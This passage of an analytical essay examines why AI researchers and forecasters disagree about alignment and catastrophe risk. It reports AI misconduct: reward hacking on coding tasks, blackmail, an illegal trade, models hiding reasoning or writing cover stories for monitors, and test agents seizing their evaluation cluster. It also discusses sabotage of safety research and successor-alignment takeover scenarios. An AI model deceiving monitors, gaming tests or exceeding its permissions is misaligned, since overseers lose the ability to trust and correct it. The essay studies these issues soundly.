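The dispute over *AI 2027* concerns the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025. The AI Futures Project accepts that this was as extreme as earlier incidents, but the prediction excluded behaviour that users had encouraged, and users were partly responsible for Grok's behaviour. Even a prediction about visible behaviour can therefore be hard to grade. None of the graded predictions tested whether researchers can align a system more capable than themselves.

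There are also too few questions to tell whether the forecasters are well calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of 20 independent events, but such events happen only half the time. There is still a 6% chance that 14 or more will happen, which would make her look well calibrated or even too cautious. With seven questions, several of them hard to grade, luck would matter far more.

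*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for different kinds of forecaster. In a similar tournament on alignment, forecasters might predict how often the best model of December 2027 will try to cheat on a fixed set of impossible coding tasks, or what share of planted flaws an automated auditor will find in a standard set of models. The organiser would have to keep some of the tasks secret so that developers couldn't train on them. The organiser would also have to ask how likely the models are to recognise that they are being tested, because otherwise a forecaster could predict the cheating rate perfectly and still be wrong about whether the models had become more honest.

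## Why informed people give such different answers

Differences in wording and in who was asked account for part of the spread in the surveys. But people who know the same experiments, and in one case work for the same company, reach very different conclusions. In January 2026 David Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction to 5–8%. In November, in lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that made ChatGPT possible, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

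### Today's models and later ones

Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he expected current strategies to be enough, and he explains why in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*. He finds it very hard to make models dishonest just by prompting them, and some well-known exceptions look to him like attempts to please. In an Apollo Research experiment, for example, a model playing a stock trader made an illegal trade after its colleagues stressed how much they were counting on it. The behaviour nearly disappeared when the instructions strongly discouraged it. He also cites Cundy and Gleave, who trained a model using a lie detector that reads its internal activity, and cut its lying from 25% to 5%. He concludes that "the tools we have now will probably suffice".

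In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Jan Leike, who then led Anthropic's Alignment Science team, drew a more cautious conclusion from similar evidence. His team has one AI try to provoke bad behaviour from the model under test, while another AI judges the result. Anthropic's models improved a great deal on this measure within six months in 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Leike had been nervous enough earlier that year to write an internal memo about alignment, which he says didn't age well. But he thinks researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what the models produce. He says that aligning superintelligence is an unsolved problem but looks increasingly solvable.

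His Anthropic colleague Evan Hubinger debated Garriga-Alonso in the comments on *alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*. Hubinger called current models "quite well aligned" but expected the problem to become substantially harder. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that basic methods for using AI to help supervise stronger AI had worked better than he expected, but he thinks a lot will start to break down once models far exceed human ability. Dalrymple is optimistic about such methods, partly because current models are more aligned than he expected.

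| Researcher | Today's models | Models far beyond human ability |
|---|---|---|
| Garriga-Alonso | Alignment basically solved | Some risk, but present tools will probably do |
| Dalrymple | More aligned than he expected | Hopeful that weaker models can help oversee stronger ones |
| Leike | Much improved | Unsolved, but looks solvable |
| Hubinger | Quite well aligned | Likely to be substantially harder |
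| Greenblatt | Oversight works better than he expected | Many methods start to break down |
| Christiano | Increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores | No fix that anyone can yet count on |

The first five largely agree about the models they can test. Christiano is more pessimistic about those as well, but he was describing the models of late 2026, ten months after Leike's post. Even Garriga-Alonso, in a profile on the website of the training programme MATS (*Adrià Garriga-Alonso*), calls alignment solved only "for models in the current paradigm" and says that some risk remains from future models. If a survey question doesn't specify which models it covers, two people with almost the same views could answer "yes" and "no".

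### How much good behaviour proves

A good test result is evidence of alignment only if a misaligned model would probably have done worse. Suppose a model has an even chance of being misaligned, and aligned models always pass a certain audit. If a misaligned model would fail the audit 90% of the time, a pass raises the chance that this model is aligned from 50% to 91%. If a misaligned model is capable enough to fail only 10% of the time, a pass raises that chance to just 53%. Two researchers can therefore accept the same audit results but disagree about what equally good results would mean for a more capable model.

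Garriga-Alonso considers the objection that today's models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He answers that they are also too weak to hide a plot. Researchers can read the reasoning that models write out before they act, and nobody had seen a model scheme to take over the world, so he asks why models would suddenly start.

This was a good argument about the models of the time, but it depends on the models' reasoning being honest and readable. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November, describes unreleased models that hide their reasoning entirely or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If that is accurate, the absence of visible plots is much weaker evidence about those models.

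Hubinger had doubted the value of written reasoning for a different reason. A model that wanted to spoil a safety experiment might only need to flip the sign of a result, which takes so little thought that the model need not write it down. Another participant replied that a model that can't write down any of its sabotage can do far less of it. Both points seem right, since monitoring can rule out elaborate sabotage without ruling out the simple kind.

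Models that recognise tests raise a similar difficulty, and Leike has some direct evidence about this. His team found and removed training data that was making Claude Opus 4.5 more suspicious of tests. The model then recognised tests less often and also behaved better, so he thinks test recognition explains only a small part of the improvement. This is reassuring about Opus 4.5 but less so about later models, and good results on one kind of test don't guarantee good results on another. Simple changes to training had brought one family of failures, including blackmail by earlier models, close to zero, yet the later Claude Opus 4.7 still often tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks.

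### Whether people can learn from failures

Garriga-Alonso compares alignment to building bridges. If a bridge falls, engineers apply what they learn to the next one, and he expects AI developers to learn from misaligned models in the same way. He doesn't think a single new model could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because training is expensive and progress has been smooth. Each aligned model can then help people align the next, slightly more capable one. He says this is like mathematical induction, in which each case is used to prove the next.

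Any step here could fail, unlike the steps of a mathematical induction. If each generation has a 95% chance of being aligned, the chance that 20 generations in a row succeed is 36%. If people notice and repair nine out of ten failures, that chance rises to 90%. The plan therefore depends heavily on failures being visible and reversible.

Hubinger worries most about misaligned models that don't have the power to take over the world themselves. Companies will probably use such a model to help design its successor, so it could align the successor to itself and leave any takeover to that more capable model. Garriga-Alonso replied that developers would have plenty of time to examine the misaligned model with the previous model's help, and that he would expect signs of sabotage in its reasoning or in lie detector results.

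They also disagreed about the size of the steps between models. Hubinger said that capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between one model and the next keeps widening. The participant who had defended monitoring, and who had worked on an index of AI capabilities, objected that this depends on the unit. If successive models can complete tasks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, the gap in hours grows, but each model still handles tasks twice as long as the last one could. Hubinger accepted that the measurement was tricky but still found the data on task length compelling. His argument depends on how hard each model is to supervise, which neither hours nor doublings measure directly.

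An incident in 2026 can support both sides. Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and took over the computing cluster that was running their evaluation. Someone who shares Garriga-Alonso's outlook could see this as a failure that people survived and can study. Christiano thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles or aim for full control. He also doubts that developers can simply train such behaviour away, because models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly.

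Forecasters divide along similar lines. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises their reasons. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could do that much damage. If they are right, society has several chances to correct its mistakes, even though individual companies may not.

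### Whether AI can do the research

Leike wants to build a model that is as good at alignment research as his own team and that the team can trust, and then let it work on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence. He expects people to be able to check its work, because alignment research is their own field. During 2025 Claude took over almost all of the team's programming and most of its reading of test transcripts. Some branches of alignment also have numerical scores, which an automated researcher can try to improve.

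Bowkis and colleagues, at Britain's AI Security Institute, argue that such a plan could fail even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. Somebody eventually has to judge whether the next model is safe, which means deciding how much each experiment reveals about behaviour in the real world and how far the results rest on the same assumptions. They call these tasks "fuzzy" because they have no clear criteria for success, and say that human judgement on some of them is systematically flawed. If developers train an AI to produce research that people approve of, its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people miss.

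When papers share an assumption, their combined evidence can be much weaker than it looks. Suppose there is an even chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own aims, and ten papers each report a result that is three times as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds that the model is safe rise to 3¹⁰ to 1, and the remaining risk is about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose there is still a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false theory of how models behave, which would make them worthless as evidence. The risk is then about 5%, nearly 3,000 times as high, even if each paper is otherwise free of errors.

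Leike concedes part of this, saying his team spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress. He suggests letting models try many ideas, filtering the findings, and having models repeat the most interesting experiments many times. He also says decisions based on research taste take up only a small fraction of his team's time.

A reader of his post objected that closely related models will tend to make the same mistakes, and that judgement isn't confined to a few separate tasks, since even a model writing routine code has to decide what to plot and which patterns to mention. The objection is strong, because repeating an experiment a hundred times with the same model can rule out bad luck but not a misunderstanding that every copy shares. The small amount of time spent on judgement isn't very reassuring either. If judgement takes 5% of the time and AI does everything else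 instantly, research will go 20 times as fast, but its conclusions will be no more reliable.

Both sides agree that AI can speed up the measurable parts of alignment research, but they disagree about whether those parts, plus human review, are enough. Human review may also not remain possible for long. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano expects large parts of AI development to soon become "extremely hard" for people to follow, so they will need AI systems to review other AI systems. Leike's plan works best if there is a long period when models are good enough to do the research but people can still understand it.

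### What insiders know, and what they stand to gain

Some people have evidence that others can't see. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. An Anthropic spokesperson said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases.

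This testimony is important, but Mills doesn't say what share of employees hold each view, and worried staff have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones. Her report does show that insiders, who have better access to the evidence, still disagree over whether to keep training.

Outsiders can't easily check what insiders have seen. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports Christiano's complaint that companies hold the key information. He said three researchers from the evaluator METR spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data and reached a conclusion similar to his about the pace of progress, but couldn't publish the results.

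Critics on both sides also suspect one another's motives. Garriga-Alonso wrote that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger, because their jobs and sense of importance depend on it. Infobae cites Gizmodo's remark that urgency helps some safety groups raise money, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation. Employees at the AI companies, by contrast, told Mills they feared their executives would put profit before safety.

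It can be hard to tell which answer serves a person's interests. In September 2026, weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took this for either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". The statement could frighten investors away or persuade them that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

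Interests also can't explain why people who share them disagree. Leike and Hubinger worked for the same company, but Leike stressed how solvable the problem looked and Hubinger stressed how much harder it would become. The leaders of the five large AI companies in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* all profit from AI, but their stated chances of doom range from about 0% to 25%. A person's interests are a good reason to check their argument, but they don't show that it is wrong.

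### Experts who don't know the arguments

Some people who don't specialize in alignment may disagree because they have never encountered the arguments. Field (2025) tested this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* with a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics. He emailed 1,090 people, including people who had written machine-learning papers, doctoral students and participants in a safety fellowship, and about 10% responded. They rated their familiarity with eight technical terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI, then read a short passage and rated the statements again.

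A third of respondents had never heard of the AI alignment problem or had only heard of it. The share was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than the supervisor, and 63% for "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence fairly well or well, a figure the paper's abstract wrongly gives as the share who had heard of it.

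People who knew alignment terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. People more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

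The evidence for that conclusion is weak. A correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² = 0.053), and a handful of safety researchers could have produced most of that correlation. Field's percentages for professions fit a group of 86 people that included 8 safety researchers, who rated the "overstated" statement about 1.7 points lower than everyone else. If they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence 2.5 points higher on the five-point scale, and the ratings as a whole had a standard deviation of 1.3, the correlation would be about −0.24 even if familiarity made no difference within either group. People may also learn the vocabulary because they already worry about AI.

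Someone can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, which is the best-known example of instrumental convergence. Since 63% were unfamiliar with the term, at least 14% agreed without knowing it.

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who thought of AI as a controllable tool tended to think the risks were overstated and to want AGI sooner. People who thought of future AI as an agent with its own drives tended to want more caution. The professions also differed, on average, in their views about capabilities.

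| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

An academic who thinks existing methods will never lead to AGI can accept every argument about the danger of superhuman agents and still see little reason to worry about today's research. Learning what "instrumental convergence" means wouldn't change her view. Unfamiliarity also can't explain why Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso disagree, since both know the arguments thoroughly.

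### Whether discussion narrows the gap

As a small persuasion experiment within his survey, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages to read. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a WIRED article about AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Respondents were slightly more concerned afterwards, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage. With groups that small, comparing two groups' final answers would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale, though comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive. The experiment shows that a passage that takes less than five minutes to read doesn't greatly change experts' opinions, which is unsurprising.

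The debate between Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso was a better opportunity to persuade, because each answered the other's actual reasons. Hubinger agreed that the current level of investment in alignment is working for now, and that using each model to help align the next is the main hope. Garriga-Alonso accepted that Anthropic's continued reliance on human review should lower confidence in his view, but said the disagreement couldn't be reduced to five or fewer decisive points. Neither gave a probability before and after the debate, so nobody can say how much closer their views became. The debate did make clear that they differed mainly over sabotage, the size of the steps between models and the value of monitoring.

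More structured discussion hasn't guaranteed agreement either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration, the concerned group estimated the risk to be more than a hundred times as high as the sceptics did.

New evidence can change experts' minds in different directions. Better-behaved models made Leike more optimistic during 2025, but faster progress in capabilities later alarmed Christiano. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (9 September 2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. According to Infobae, by November he had raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two thirds. He said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than people had in the previous decade. He also said that AI could by then acceptably do about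 40% of a set of freelance jobs that take about ten hours each, up from less than 2% a year earlier.

Part of the gap between Dalrymple and Christiano may therefore come from when they spoke. Asking both the same question on the same day would be a fair test of whether they disagree, but nobody appears to have done this.

### Half doubt, half disagreement

Two experts can give different forecasts even though each thinks the other's is quite possible. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) separates each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts. On many questions, LEAP's experts give a middle forecast, a lower one that they think the result has a 25% chance of falling below, and an upper one that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. The gap between the lower and upper forecasts shows how unsure each expert is. Across all such questions, uncertainty within individual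 experts accounted for 49% of the total variation and disagreement between experts for 51%.

The usual way to divide variation like this is the law of total variance. If expert *i* expects a result of μ*i* with a standard deviation of σ*i*, and every expert counts equally, then

total variance = average of σ*i*² + variance of μ*i*.

The first term measures the experts' own uncertainty, and the second measures disagreement between them. For example, if one expert expects AI to score 60% on a mathematics test, another expects 80%, and both have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of their variances is 100. Each expectation is 10 points from the mean of 70%, so the variance between them is also 100, and the total is 200.

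Much of the doubt about where AI is heading would therefore remain even if discussion resolved every disagreement. If the LEAP experts agreed completely but each remained as unsure as before, the total variance would fall by 51%. The standard deviation, which is in the same units as the forecasts, would fall by only 30%, because √0.49 = 0.7.

LEAP's even split comes mostly from forecasts of capabilities and adoption, and wouldn't necessarily apply to alignment. The split would also look different for a yes-or-no event, where disagreement can be a small share of the total variance even when experts are far from agreeing. If half of a panel gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance and the other half gives it 50%, the average variance within experts is (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5)/2 = 0.17, and the variance between them is 0.04. Disagreement then makes up only 19% of the total, although one half of the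 panel thinks a catastrophe is five times as likely as the other half does.

### Averages that describe nobody

Even the same person can give very different numbers when the event, the period or the conditions change. Infobae reports Christiano's September figures, and *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports a later one. The estimate for superintelligence comes from *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

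| When in 2026 | Event | Period or condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control | Within one year | 4% |
| September | Catastrophic loss of control | Within three years | 15% |
| November | AI takeover | The next year | About 10% |
| November | AI takeover | If developers build AI as fast as they can | About 50% |
| November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Within a year, with no slowdown | About 33% |

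The one-year estimate seems to have more than doubled in two months, if he meant the same event both times. Most of the other differences aren't changes of mind, and a newspaper could accurately quote him at either 4% or 50%. He also stressed that he has no quantitative model and that any such number is somebody's subjective opinion.

Combining several people's numbers makes this worse, because the numbers are for different things. Dalrymple's 5–8% is for extinction, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Hubinger's figure of over 10% is for extinction within a decade. Greenblatt's 7% is for takeover if the world makes a great effort to prevent it, and Christiano's figure of about 50% is for takeover if developers rush. The four numbers average about 18% (taking 6.5% for Dalrymple and 10% for Hubinger), but that isn't the chance of any particular event.

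Averaging survey answers can even make experts who agree appear divided. Suppose 100 researchers all believe that today's models are well aligned and that nobody knows how to align superhuman ones. An organiser asks them whether alignment research is succeeding. Half think of today's models and say yes, and the other half think of superhuman models and say no. The organiser then reports that the field is evenly split.

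Averaging helps when people forecast the same well-defined event and make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out, as they did in the 2022 Persuasion Tournament. It becomes a problem when their answers rest on different assumptions.

In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute dealt with one such assumption, the speed of AI progress, by asking LEAP's panellists about separate scenarios. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. Suppose two experts accept both figures and, for simplicity, assume that one of these two scenarios will happen. If the first gives rapid progress an 80% chance and the second gives it 20%, their overall estimates are 8.4% and 3.6%. They disagree only about how fast AI will improve, though it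 may look like they disagree about how dangerous it is. The average of their estimates is 6%, which neither expert believes is the risk in either scenario.
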